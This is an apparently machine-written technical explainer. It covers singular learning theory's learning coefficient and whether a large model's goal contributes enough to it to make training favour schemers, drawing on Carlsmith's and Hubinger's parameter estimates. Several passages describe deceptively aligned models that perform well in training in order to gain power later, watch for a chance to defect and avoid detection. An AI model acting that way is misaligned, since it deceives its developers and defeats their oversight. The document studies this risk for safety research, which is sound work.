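# How much of a large model's learning coefficient its goals could account for

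## Learning coefficients, parameter volume and the argument about goals

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed since the early 2000s. It covers statistical models in which many different parameter settings give exactly the same predictions. Neural networks are such models, and much of classical statistical theory does not apply to them. The theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, roughly measures how many slightly altered versions of a trained network would perform almost as well.

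AI safety researchers use λ because it bears on which of several equally good solutions training will find. Some writers expect training to favour deceptive models because a deceptive model can have a simpler goal than the one its developers intended. A common reply is that a goal takes up so little of a large network that the difference in simplicity hardly matters. Singular learning theory makes this reply precise enough to check.

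### Loss, parameter space and degeneracy

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. The loss measures how badly the network does at its training task. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word (or word fragment) that actually came next. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly computes the loss on a small random batch of examples and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. Each possible setting of a network's d weights is a point in a d-dimensional parameter space. The loss is the height above each point, and training moves the network downhill.

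A network rarely reaches its lowest loss at only one setting of its parameters, partly because of its architecture. Many networks use neurons called ReLUs, which leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling the weights that lead into such a neuron and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that two matrices in a language model's attention layers affect the output only through their product. Very many pairs of matrices therefore give the same output.

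Other reasons depend on what the network has learned. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros. The matching row of the matrix before it can then take any values, because its output is multiplied by zero. Freedom to change the weights without changing the loss is called degeneracy. In a conversation with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet called the ReLU rescaling a "boring" case, since it is present whatever the network has learned. Degeneracy becomes interesting where it differs between solutions, because those differences reflect different ways of solving the task.

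Levine notes that a large network has an astronomical number of weight settings that fit its training examples perfectly but produce widely different outputs on other inputs. We therefore can't tell from a low loss which of these settings training has found.

### How volume defines the learning coefficient

Take a solution and allow a small excess loss, ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of parameter space in which the loss exceeds its minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero the volume shrinks too, and Watanabe showed that, for losses that are smooth in a suitable sense, it follows the law

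V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant that depends on the case, and the whole number m is the multiplicity. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is always a positive rational number. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) states, multiplying the tolerance by a changes the volume by a factor of a^λ. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly and near-optimal settings stay plentiful even under a strict tolerance, which is what "simple" means in this theory.

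Four toy losses show how the law works. In each, the weights range between −1 and 1.

The loss w₁² + w₂² depends on both weights. The region within tolerance is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ is 1.

If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ is still a parameter but has no effect on the loss. The region is then a strip of width 2√ε running the whole length of the square. Its area is 4√ε, so the exponent falls to 1/2. Cutting the tolerance ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the strip to a tenth of its area, compared with a hundredth for the disc.

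The loss w₁²w₂² is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. The region within tolerance lies close to both arms of the cross, and the area of this region is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent is again 1/2, but the extra logarithm makes m equal to 2.

The last loss, w₁⁴, has a single weight and is very flat near its minimum. The region is an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

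| Loss | λ | m | Volume at ε = 0.01 | Volume at ε = 0.0001 | Volume shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 100 |
| w₁² (w₂ idle) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 10 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.22 | 5.9 |
| w₁⁴ (one weight) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 3.2 |

(For w₁²w₂² the factor of 5.9 creeps up towards 10 at ever smaller tolerances, since the logarithm changes slowly and the exponent takes over.)

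In the simplest cases, λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues write this as ½(N − N_free), where N is the total number of weights and N_free is the number that have no effect on the loss. If the loss is a sum of ten squares, one for each weight, the coefficient is 5. If two of the squares are removed, two weights no longer affect the loss and the coefficient is 4. The rule also holds in some small networks. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) compares two solutions of a miniature network, one of which constrains three more parameters than the other. That solution has a coefficient 1.5 higher, as the rule implies (8.5 against 7), but a lower loss (0.048 against 0.069).

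The rule does not cover losses such as w₁⁴, whose curvature at the minimum is zero. A count based on curvature would give zero effective parameters, although the loss depends on w₁. An introductory post, *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, uses cases like this to argue that the volume exponent is the right notion of dimension. It also gives a rule for losses that are products of even powers. A weight with exponent 2k contributes the candidate value 1/(2k), λ is the smallest candidate, and m is the number of weights with that value. In w₁²w₂², both weights contribute 1/2, so the multiplicity m is 2.

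In general, the learning coefficient λ of a model with d parameters is at most d/2. A network with a trillion weights therefore has a learning coefficient of at most 500 billion, and any degeneracy in directions that leave the loss unchanged lowers the coefficient.

### The local version, and how researchers measure it

A large network has many solutions, and Watanabe's original learning coefficient describes the whole parameter space at once. Lau and colleagues introduced the local learning coefficient (LLC), which applies the same definition inside a small ball around one trained solution. This local version makes it possible to compare two networks.

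Nobody can compute the LLC of a large network exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. The method starts at the trained weights, perturbs them at random while favoring settings with low loss, and records the average rise in loss. The estimate is that rise multiplied by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples, so a smaller rise gives a smaller estimate.

λ also has a reading in terms of information. Describing a region of parameter space takes more bits the smaller the region is, and Lau and colleagues show that λ is roughly the number of extra bits it takes to halve an already small error. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this with the practical business of shrinking models. Across the Pythia family of language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, they found that models with a larger estimated LLC tend to be harder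 to compress. This is some reassurance that the estimates track real complexity at that scale, where the true values are unknown.

One feature of the definition that matters for the argument about goals is that λ describes the limit of vanishing tolerance, which a real network never reaches. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the gap with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c is 0.1, the two terms are equal at a loss of about 0.0002. When the tolerance is well above that level, the volume shrinks as it would for w⁴ alone, with an exponent of 1/4. The exponent becomes 1/2 only when the tolerance is well below it. A weight with a very slight influence on the loss can therefore count in full towards λ while making little difference to the volume at any tolerance that training reaches.

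Second, the region that V(ε) measures contains every nearby setting with a good enough score, including settings that have the same average score but behave differently. Bushnaq and colleagues propose excluding such settings with a "behavioural loss", which measures how far a network's outputs depart from those of the original network. The learning coefficient of the behavioural loss is never smaller than that of the ordinary loss.

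### From volume to selection: the free energy formula

Volume matters for training because of a result about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over all weight settings, and reweights each setting by how well it predicted the data to get the posterior. The posterior probability of a region of parameter space depends on how well the settings in it fit the data and on the region's volume.

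The free energy, F, of a region is minus the logarithm of its unnormalised posterior weight, so a low free energy means a high probability. For a small region around one solution, and for a large number of examples n, Watanabe's formula reads

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss per example at that solution. In words: the free energy is a penalty for inaccuracy, which grows in proportion to the data, plus a penalty for complexity, which grows only with its logarithm. (A multiplicity above 1 brings in a smaller correction, −(m−1) log log n.)

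The second term follows from the volume law. After n examples, the learner can distinguish two settings only if their losses differ by at least about 1/n, so the settings it cannot rule out around a solution are those within a tolerance of ε = 1/n. By the volume law, they fill a volume of about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n. In classical statistics, where every parameter matters and λ is d/2, each parameter adds ½ log n to this term.

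Because n grows much faster than log n, a more accurate solution eventually becomes more probable, but with less data a simpler and slightly less accurate one can hold most of the probability. Suppose one solution has a coefficient 10 lower than its rival's and a loss 0.001 higher. These differences balance when n/log n reaches 10,000, at about 117,000 examples, and with fewer examples the simpler solution is more probable. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to a simple misaligned solution competing with a complex aligned one, and concludes that even training data that single out the intended behaviour may not be enough. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Regret, the shortfall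 from the best achievable reward, replaces the loss.

When two solutions have the same loss, the accuracy terms cancel and the comparison depends on λ. *Patterning* (2026) describes the local coefficient as the quantity that determines which algorithm the posterior favours among those with equal loss. This is the relevant case for deceptive models, which by definition do well in training.

All of this is exact for Bayesian learning, but nobody trains large networks that way. How closely SGD follows the posterior is still an open question, as Elliott and colleagues say of their own results. Murfet told Filan that applying the theory's predictions to SGD is a guess to check by experiment, not a rigorous step.

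Experiments give moderate support to the idea that volume explains what training finds. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, which practitioners know improve generalisation, the estimated LLC fell and test accuracy rose. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested the idea more directly. For several binary networks, whose weights take only two values, they estimated how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. They then compared SGD-style training with picking at random among the settings that fit the training data. Gradient training generalised better, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. Volume therefore looks like a better guide when data are plentiful, as they are for large models. However, this evidence concerns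 test accuracy in small networks, and extending it to goals would go well beyond what was tested.

### Why anyone compares the volumes of goals

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model has a terminal goal, something it pursues for its own sake, which need not be related to its training task. It understands that it is in training and reasons that performing well will preserve its chances of achieving that goal later. During training, it may score at least as well as a model that shares its developers' goals. Carlsmith put the chance of this outcome at about 25%, given ordinary training methods and a goal-directed model sophisticated enough to scheme.

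The simplicity argument for expecting schemers starts from the claim that almost any ambitious long-term goal gives a model a reason to scheme. (Carlsmith's deliberately silly example is maximising hydrogen.) A model that behaves well because it has the intended goal needs that specific goal, and something like "follow instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way" may be complicated. Some of the many goals that lead to scheming are perhaps simpler, so if training favours simple solutions, it could produce one of those instead.

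In a toy analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger treats a model's complexity as the sum of three parts: the world model (what the network knows about how things work), the procedure it uses to choose actions, and the goal. In this analysis, the schemer and the well-meaning model share the first two parts and differ only in the "goal slot", a separable place in the network where one goal could replace another without changing anything else.

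Counting goals does not settle what training will select because, as Carlsmith observes, a tally of possible schemers yields a probability only if training is equally likely to land on each of them. A Bayesian learner responds to how much of parameter space fits the data, so the natural comparison is between the volume of weight settings that serve one goal and the volume that serve another. The number of goals still matters, because a thousand schemer goals with the same volume each would together have a thousand times the volume of one. This is a separate argument, which would hold even if no goal were simpler than any other.

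Against the simplicity argument, Carlsmith replies that the differences in simplicity between goals may be quite small. Any capable model has to understand honesty, reward and human wishes in any case, a schemer perhaps most of all, so the intended goal saves or costs only whatever it takes to turn an existing concept into something to pursue. Carlsmith reckons this in parameters, as a minute fraction of a large model's capacity, and does not mention λ. In the terms of singular learning theory the reply has three premises:

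1. Given a world model, a goal needs very few parameters.
2. Its contribution to λ is therefore tiny, and the rest of the network is the same whichever goal it serves.
3. A tiny share of λ makes a negligible difference to what training selects.

If all three premises hold, simplicity gives training almost no bias toward schemers over models with the intended goal, and anyone who expects schemers has to argue for them on other grounds. But any one of the premises could fail while the other two hold. The number of parameters in a goal is an empirical question, and so far there are mostly rough estimates. Going from that number to λ assumes that a coefficient defined for a whole network can be divided into parts and that a goal slot exists. The third premise is about the goal's share of the coefficient, but the free energy formula contains the difference between two coefficients, multiplied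 by log n. Each premise therefore needs its own test, in order, because the second and third build on the small number from the first.

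## Estimates of how many parameters a goal needs

Premise 1 is that a goal needs very few parameters once a model has a good world model. Whether this is true depends on what counts as part of the goal, and writers have counted three different things.

Some estimates of a goal's size include the whole concept of the thing wanted. For a model that wants to be honest, this means everything in the weights that lets it tell honest statements from dishonest ones. Others include only a pointer, meaning whatever marks one of the model's existing concepts as the thing to pursue. The broadest definition includes all the dispositions that go with pursuing the goal, such as habits of attention, rules of thumb and, in a schemer, the routine of checking whether it is time to stop cooperating. By the estimates below, a concept might take a million parameters and a pointer to it 50, but nobody has estimated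 how many the dispositions take.

### How Hubinger ranks models on simplicity

Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk, greatly influenced the practice of comparing models by their goals alone. Hubinger assumes training so thorough that any model doing well in it must fully understand what its developers want. Hubinger defines a model's complexity as the length of the code needed to write the algorithm in its weights. Carlsmith discusses the talk's three-part toy analysis, in which only the goal differs between models.

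Hubinger then compares three kinds of model that behave identically in training. An "internally aligned" model has the intended goal written out in full in its weights. A "corrigibly aligned" model instead has a pointer to the place in its world model that describes what the developers want. The pointer takes fewer bits than the full goal, but it has to pick out the right thing in every situation that training covers. Hubinger's example is a duckling that has to care about its mother. "The first thing you see" is a short pointer, but it fails for a duckling raised by humans, and a pointer that also works for that duckling takes more bits. A "deceptively aligned" model, which Carlsmith calls a schemer, only needs the bits for the simplest long-term goal available, such as collecting gold coins. It works out what the developers want while it runs.

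As the intended goal gets more complicated, the internally aligned and corrigibly aligned models both become more complex, but the schemer does not. For a complicated enough goal, Hubinger therefore ranks the schemer as simplest, the corrigibly aligned model next and the internally aligned model last.

This ranking doesn't give the size of the differences, as Hubinger acknowledges. Developers could perhaps overcome a 10-bit advantage for the schemer with a modest change to training, but a 10,000-bit advantage might require them to redesign training fundamentally. Hubinger said it was unclear which figure is closer to the truth.

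Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) later argued in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that the relevant quantity is the length of a goal's description given a good world model, since every competitive model has to have such a world model. By that measure, the goal of predicting the next word needs almost no description, and is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. But they think the goal of satisfying human preferences could take many bits, because even a pointer to those preferences has to specify where they are in the world model. So the case for expecting schemers is weak for a model that only predicts text and stronger for one that developers train to do what people want.

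### What a whole concept costs

Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses rather than by code length. Changing the programming language can shift every code length by a constant. People usually ignore this constant, but it could easily be larger than the difference between two goals if they differ by only a few dozen bits. Parameters are also a resource that training has to allocate, since a model that uses fewer on its goal has more left for doing its task well.

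Carlsmith's first estimate prices the concept of honesty in a model with a trillion parameters, which is roughly the size Carlsmith assumes for GPT-4.

- At most 1% of the model's capacity goes to concepts as complex as honesty. That is 10 billion parameters.
- The model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Dividing 10 billion by 10,000 gives a million parameters for each.
- Suppose the simplest schemer's goal takes a single parameter. Leaving honesty out of the goal then saves at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

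Carlsmith calls this conservative and points out that Webster's unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. With that many concepts, the number of parameters per concept falls to 20,000.

The division is the weak step because it gives the average number of parameters per concept, which Carlsmith uses as a maximum. The average would be the maximum only if every concept used the same number of parameters. From the inputs, we can conclude only that any single concept uses fewer than 10 billion. If honesty uses 100 times the average, it uses 100 million parameters, or one ten-thousandth of the model.

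Some evidence suggests that equal amounts of knowledge do not take equal numbers of parameters. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of heavily compressed small models, cites a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that models store knowledge at 2 bits per parameter if it appears 1,000 times in training, but at only 1 bit if it appears 100 times, so rarer knowledge takes about twice as many parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested a wide range of models on 1,400 factual questions of graded obscurity and found that rarer facts need larger models. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

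People write about honesty all the time, so these effects probably mean that it needs fewer parameters per bit than an average concept. It could still need many parameters in total if there is a lot to know about it, but neither study measures how much there is.

A much larger figure comes from people who think human values are irreducibly complicated. Arbital's *Complexity of value* claims that if an AI had to be complete from the start and could learn nothing further by looking at humans, its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on how much. In their model, a designer gives a very capable agent a fixed objective that scores outcomes, and the agent, which knows its environment, maximises it. The minimum number of bits the objective must carry to keep the result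 above a safety threshold grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome and the number of fallback outcomes the agent needs in case that one is out of reach. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of fallbacks.

No such objective would fit in the network. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate a trillion parameters hold about 450 gigabytes, which is too little to store even one of those outcomes.

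The bound does not apply to premise 1, though it would make the premise untenable if it did. It is a bound on what the designer has to supply, whereas premise 1 concerns what remains to be added once the world model contains most of it. The theorem assumes that the designer's preferences are statistically independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about, and its main version assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. (Marklund and colleagues relax the second assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the number of fallbacks would stay very large.) Under these assumptions, an agent can know the world perfectly and still have no idea what people want, but a language model learns a great deal from its training text about what people want.

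Carlsmith himself objects to the million-parameter figure because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, so the parameters for that concept cancel out when one compares the two models.

### What a pointer costs

The parameters needed to turn the concept into a goal do not cancel. Carlsmith illustrates this with pleasure and wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of beauty in things that are imperfect, impermanent and incomplete. Wabi-sabi probably takes more parameters to represent. But if a model has both concepts, and its goal amounts to "go for that", where "that" is one of them, it is hard to see why pointing at wabi-sabi should take many more parameters than pointing at pleasure.

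One possible reason is that the model keeps its concepts in something like a database, with the simplest ones first. In Carlsmith's example, pleasure takes 23 parameters to represent and is entry number 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 and is entry number 125,355. Later entries have longer addresses. In binary, 15 has 4 digits and 125,355 has 17. So even on this picture, the addresses differ by only 13 bits, although the concepts differ by nearly 10,000 parameters. Someone would also still have to explain why concepts that take fewer parameters to store should have shorter addresses.

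Carlsmith thinks the simplicity argument is strongest when it is based on how easy concepts are to point at, rather than how complex they are. Suppose that in a numbered list of concepts, the intended goal is entry 12,634 and reward is entry 35,364. Their addresses take 14 and 16 bits. If any goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100 entries, its address takes at most 7 bits, which makes the schemer at least 7 bits simpler than either alternative. Many goals would motivate scheming, so it is more likely that one of them is near the front of the list.

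The second estimate puts a ceiling on this advantage.

- The model has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15) that could in principle become goals.
- Fifty binary digits are enough to give each concept its own label, so the average label need not exceed 50 bits.
- Each bit takes one parameter.
- The intended goal has a pointer of about average length. Even if the schemer's pointer cost nothing, the difference would be at most 50 parameters, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion.

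The number of concepts matters least, as Carlsmith notes, because the length of a label grows only with the logarithm of that number. With 500,000 concepts the label is 19 bits long, and squaring the number of concepts doubles the length. An estimate of 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15, is very high, because a trillion-parameter model storing 3.6 bits per parameter could not hold that many separately. Most of them would have to be combinations of others.

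One parameter per bit looks cautious too. By Morris and colleagues' figure, 50 bits would take about 14 parameters. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It measures the capacity of adapters, which are small sets of trainable numbers added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. Adding a pointer to a finished world model is a similar kind of change. Tan, Du and Feng trained adapters to memorise random sequences. On a small model, the adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when they trained all the weights. Of two adapters of about equal size, the one on the model's attention layers stored a third less than the one on its other main layers. The worst method they tried, which trains a set of vectors placed in front of the input, stored only 0.19 bits per parameter. At that rate, 50 bits would take about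 260 parameters.

However, all these experiments measured how much a network can hold when researchers give it more random data than it has room for. A large model doesn't have to store the choice of a goal that compactly. It might spread 50 bits over thousands of weights, and the capacity measurements don't rule this out. The assumption of efficient coding therefore has the least support. If the network picked out its goal with a list of 10,000 numbers, the pointer would take up 10,000 parameters, or one part in 100 million. Experiments on random data also can't measure how much smaller a pointer can be when it reuses what the model has already learned. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on an untrained network stored slightly more than adapters on a pretrained one, once they could adjust the scale of its output.

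The pointer to a goal could be shorter or longer than average. *The Pointers Problem* argues that the pointers, rather than the values themselves, are the conceptually difficult part of human values, because what people care about depends on latent variables, which they infer rather than observe directly. If a network divides up the world differently from the people who trained it, it may have no single entry for "helpful, harmless and honest", and the pointer would have to be assembled from many entries. A thousand pointers of 50 bits each would take 50,000 parameters, or one part in 20 million.

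On the other hand, the intended goal and the reward process come up constantly in training, which may make them easier than average to point at, and Carlsmith counts this in their favour. For a related reason, Carlsmith doubts the simplicity argument as a whole. If training searched for the simplest long-term goal, it should produce models whose goal is something like hydrogen even when hydrogen never came up in training, which Carlsmith finds hard to believe.

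### What the dispositions cost

Both estimates assume that models differ only in their goals, and therefore that each model stores its goal in a separable part, which many researchers doubt. If pursuing a goal also means having the habits and reasoning that go with it, neither estimate counts all the parameters needed, and it isn't clear which model needs more.

A schemer has to conclude that it should play along, keep checking for a chance to act, and avoid being caught. Hubinger argues that this makes it slower but not more complex, because it works out its strategy afresh on each input and the strategy exists only in the network's temporary activations, not in its weights. Carlsmith is less sure, because such reasoning may need machinery of its own, and if the model stores the conclusion "do well in training" to avoid working it out again, that takes up parameters just as a goal would.

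A model that wants to do its task for its own sake may have extra dispositions. Carlsmith imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because they love stacking bricks and the other for a payment at the end. The one who loves it probably has more tastes and rules of thumb about bricks, and those would take up parameters in a network.

The closest available estimate is for computation. Carlsmith supposes that a schemer needs at least 10 steps of reasoning to decide to play along, in a network that can perform fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence. That is about 0.1% of the computation, a thousand times larger than the 0.0001% of parameters that the schemer saves under the million-parameter estimate. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal, though both effects could be negligible next to factors such as when developers stop training.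 The two percentages are hard to compare because nobody knows how much extra computation would offset one saved parameter in training. The capacity measurements don't settle this either, because they come from memorised data, and Li argues that skills, unlike facts, can be compressed into fewer parameters as training methods improve.

### How far the results move

The table varies the inputs for concepts and pointers but keeps the model at a trillion parameters. That is still a reasonable round number, because the largest open model in Li's sample has 1.6 trillion and Li's rough estimates suggest that several closed models may be larger. A pointer of fixed size would be an even smaller share of a larger model.

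| What is counted | Inputs | Parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 1% of capacity, 10,000 concepts (Carlsmith) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Concept | 1% of capacity, 500,000 concepts | 20,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| Concept | 10% of capacity, 10,000 concepts | 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Concept | As Carlsmith, but 100 times the average cost | 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
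| Pointer | 2^50 concepts, one parameter per bit (Carlsmith) | 50 | 1 in 20 billion |
| Pointer | 500,000 concepts, 3.6 bits per parameter | 5 | 1 in 200 billion |
| Pointer | 2^50 concepts, 0.19 bits per parameter | 260 | 1 in 4 billion |
| Pointer | A list of 10,000 numbers | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Pointer | 1,000 pointers of 50 bits, one parameter per bit | 50,000 | 1 in 20 million |

The estimates in the pointer rows differ by a factor of 10,000, but even the largest is a tiny fraction of the network. The estimates in the concept rows are larger, but a schemer and an honest model both need those parameters. Premise 1 therefore seems to hold if a goal is a pointer, and only a very inefficient pointer would make it false. If a goal also includes the dispositions, no estimate supports the premise.

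Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be quite small once the model has a good world model. That is compatible with Hubinger's worrying case, an advantage of 10,000 bits, which Hubinger thought might require developers to redesign training. At one parameter per bit, 10,000 bits is only a hundred-millionth of a trillion-parameter model.

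## Whether a learning coefficient can be divided into shares

Under Premise 2, a goal contributes very little to λ because it has few parameters. Parameters are easy to divide up, so if a pointer takes 50 of them, the rest of the network has the remainder. But λ describes how the volume around a whole solution shrinks, and no general rule assigns part of λ to each weight.

### When coefficients add

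λ divides exactly when the loss is a sum of terms and no two terms share a weight. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves that the coefficient of the whole is then the sum of the terms' coefficients. In the loss w₁² + w₂⁴, the terms have coefficients of 1/2 and 1/4, so λ is 3/4.

The proof uses the integral behind the free energy, in which each weight setting counts in proportion to e^(−n × loss). The loss is a sum with one term for each group of weights, so this exponential is a product. If the prior also treats the groups as independent, the integral splits into one factor for each group. Taking the logarithm turns the product back into a sum, so the λ log n terms add.

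The rule fails when weights interact, as two tiny networks show. Suppose the correct output is always zero. If two weights each multiply the same input x and the network adds the results, the output is (w₁ + w₂)x and the loss is proportional to (w₁ + w₂)². If the second weight instead multiplies the output of the first, the output is w₁w₂x and the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂². Large networks contain many of both arrangements.

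One way to look for a weight's share is to hold the other weight fixed and compute the learning coefficient for the weight that can still vary, which is called a restricted learning coefficient. The table gives the results at the solution where both weights are zero.

| Loss | Only w₁ free | Only w₂ free | Sum | λ with both free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
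| (w₁ + w₂)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

For (w₁ + w₂)², each weight seems to need an exact value when the other is held fixed. When both are free, the network can raise one and lower the other by the same amount without changing its output, so only one direction increases the loss. For w₁²w₂², holding either weight at zero makes the output zero whatever the other's value. The volume then does not shrink and the restricted coefficient is 0, although the volume does shrink when both weights are free.

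The share of w₂ could also be defined as the increase in the coefficient when w₂ becomes free after w₁. This increase is 0 for (w₁ + w₂)² and 1/2 for w₁²w₂², and in both cases it differs from the restricted coefficient. The two measures agree in the first two rows, where the weights do not interact.

Removing a weight from the loss altogether gives a third answer. Lin proves that when two factors have no weights in common, the coefficient of their product is the smaller of their two coefficients, so λ is 1/4 for w₁²w₂⁴. Without w₂, the loss would be w₁² and λ would rise to 1/2, so w₂ has a negative share by this measure.

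### What restricted coefficients measure

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) introduced two ways to restrict the learning coefficient for language models and called the restricted coefficients "refined".

One is to hold every weight outside a chosen component V fixed. If vol(t) is the volume of settings of V that change the loss by less than t, the weight-restricted coefficient is

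λ_V = −lim log₂ [vol(t/2) / vol(t)] as t → 0

One way to restrict a learning coefficient is to vary only a subset of the weights, V, hold the rest fixed, and compute the exponent of the volume law for V alone. The other is to leave all the weights free but compute the loss on different data, such as computer code instead of general text, which gives a data-restricted coefficient. Wang and colleagues also combine the two.

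Wang and colleagues applied both to the attention heads of a small two-layer language model. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They followed each head's weight-restricted coefficient through training, and the curves fell into groups that matched what the heads did. In the second layer, heads that performed simple operations, such as continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, ended with lower coefficients. Heads that memorised common word sequences ended with higher ones, and the coefficient tended to rise with the number of sequences memorised. Two of the pattern-continuing heads had nearly identical coefficients on the training data, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. When the researchers disabled each head in turn, they found that this head mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters.

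So restricted coefficients are informative about components, although Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values. A component's coefficient measures how precisely its weights have to be set while everything else stays fixed. These coefficients are not shares, because the coefficients of all the components need not add up to λ. Restricting the data doesn't produce shares either. The pattern-continuing heads had higher coefficients on code than on the full training distribution, and a share cannot be larger than the whole.

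For the same reason, a goal's share cannot be isolated by choosing data on which the goal matters. The loss on a mixture of two kinds of data is an average of two losses that depend on the same weights, so Lin's rule for sums does not apply. If both losses are proportional to w₁², each has a coefficient of 1/2, and their average also has a coefficient of 1/2 rather than 1.

### A ceiling on what a few weights can add

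One general bound does hold. Hold k weights at their trained values and call the restricted coefficient of all the others λ₀. Freeing the k weights then raises the coefficient by at most k/2:

λ ≤ λ₀ + k/2

The argument has four steps.

1. Let K be the excess loss. K is smooth and never negative, so near the solution its slope is at most a constant times √K. (A steeper slope would carry K below zero a short distance away.) It follows that √K is Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most some constant M times the distance moved.
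2. Take any setting of the other weights for which K is below ε/4 while the k weights stay fixed. There, √K is below √ε/2.
3. Now move the k weights by a distance of at most √ε/(2M). This adds at most √ε/2 to √K, so √K stays below √ε and K stays below ε.
4. Each setting from step 2 therefore comes with a k-dimensional ball of radius √ε/(2M), whose volume is proportional to ε^(k/2). The near-optimal volume is at least a constant times V₀(ε/4) · ε^(k/2), where V₀ is the volume with the k weights fixed. It can't shrink faster than ε^(λ₀ + k/2), apart from logarithms.

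If the other weights have no effect on the loss while the k weights stay fixed, λ₀ is 0 and the bound is k/2. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) quotes this special case as a theorem of Watanabe's. If the k weights are all of the model's weights, the bound is the maximum, d/2.

A pointer of 50 parameters can therefore add at most 25 to λ, and a pointer of 10,000 parameters at most 5,000, in a network where λ could be as large as 500 billion. The same limits apply to the pointer's own restricted coefficient. So within a single solution, a pointer with few parameters can make only a small contribution to λ.

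The ceiling limits how far λ can rise, but freeing a weight can also lower λ. In the loss (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² − w₄)², holding w₄ at zero gives a coefficient of 3/4. Freeing w₄ lowers it to 1/2, because w₄ can now cancel w₁² + w₂² + w₃².

A more serious gap is that the bound compares a solution with a partly frozen copy of itself, whereas the argument about schemers compares two solutions, which may differ in the geometry of all their other weights. For example, a network might have 1,000 weights, u₁ to u₁₀₀₀, all multiplied by a single gate v. Its output is v(u₁x₁ + … + u₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀), and the correct output is again always zero. If the inputs are independent and have the same variance, the loss is proportional to v²(u₁² + … + u₁₀₀₀²). In one solution, every u is zero, so the loss is zero whatever v is.

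- If v is 0, the gate is shut. The coefficients of the two factors are 1/2 and 500, and by Lin's rule for products λ is the smaller one, 1/2.
- If v is 1, the gate is open and every u has to stay close to zero, so λ is 500.

These two solutions have the same loss, the same outputs and the same values for 1,000 of their 1,001 weights, but their learning coefficients differ by 499.5. Both satisfy the bound, because freeing v adds 1/2 to the coefficient of the first and nothing to that of the second.

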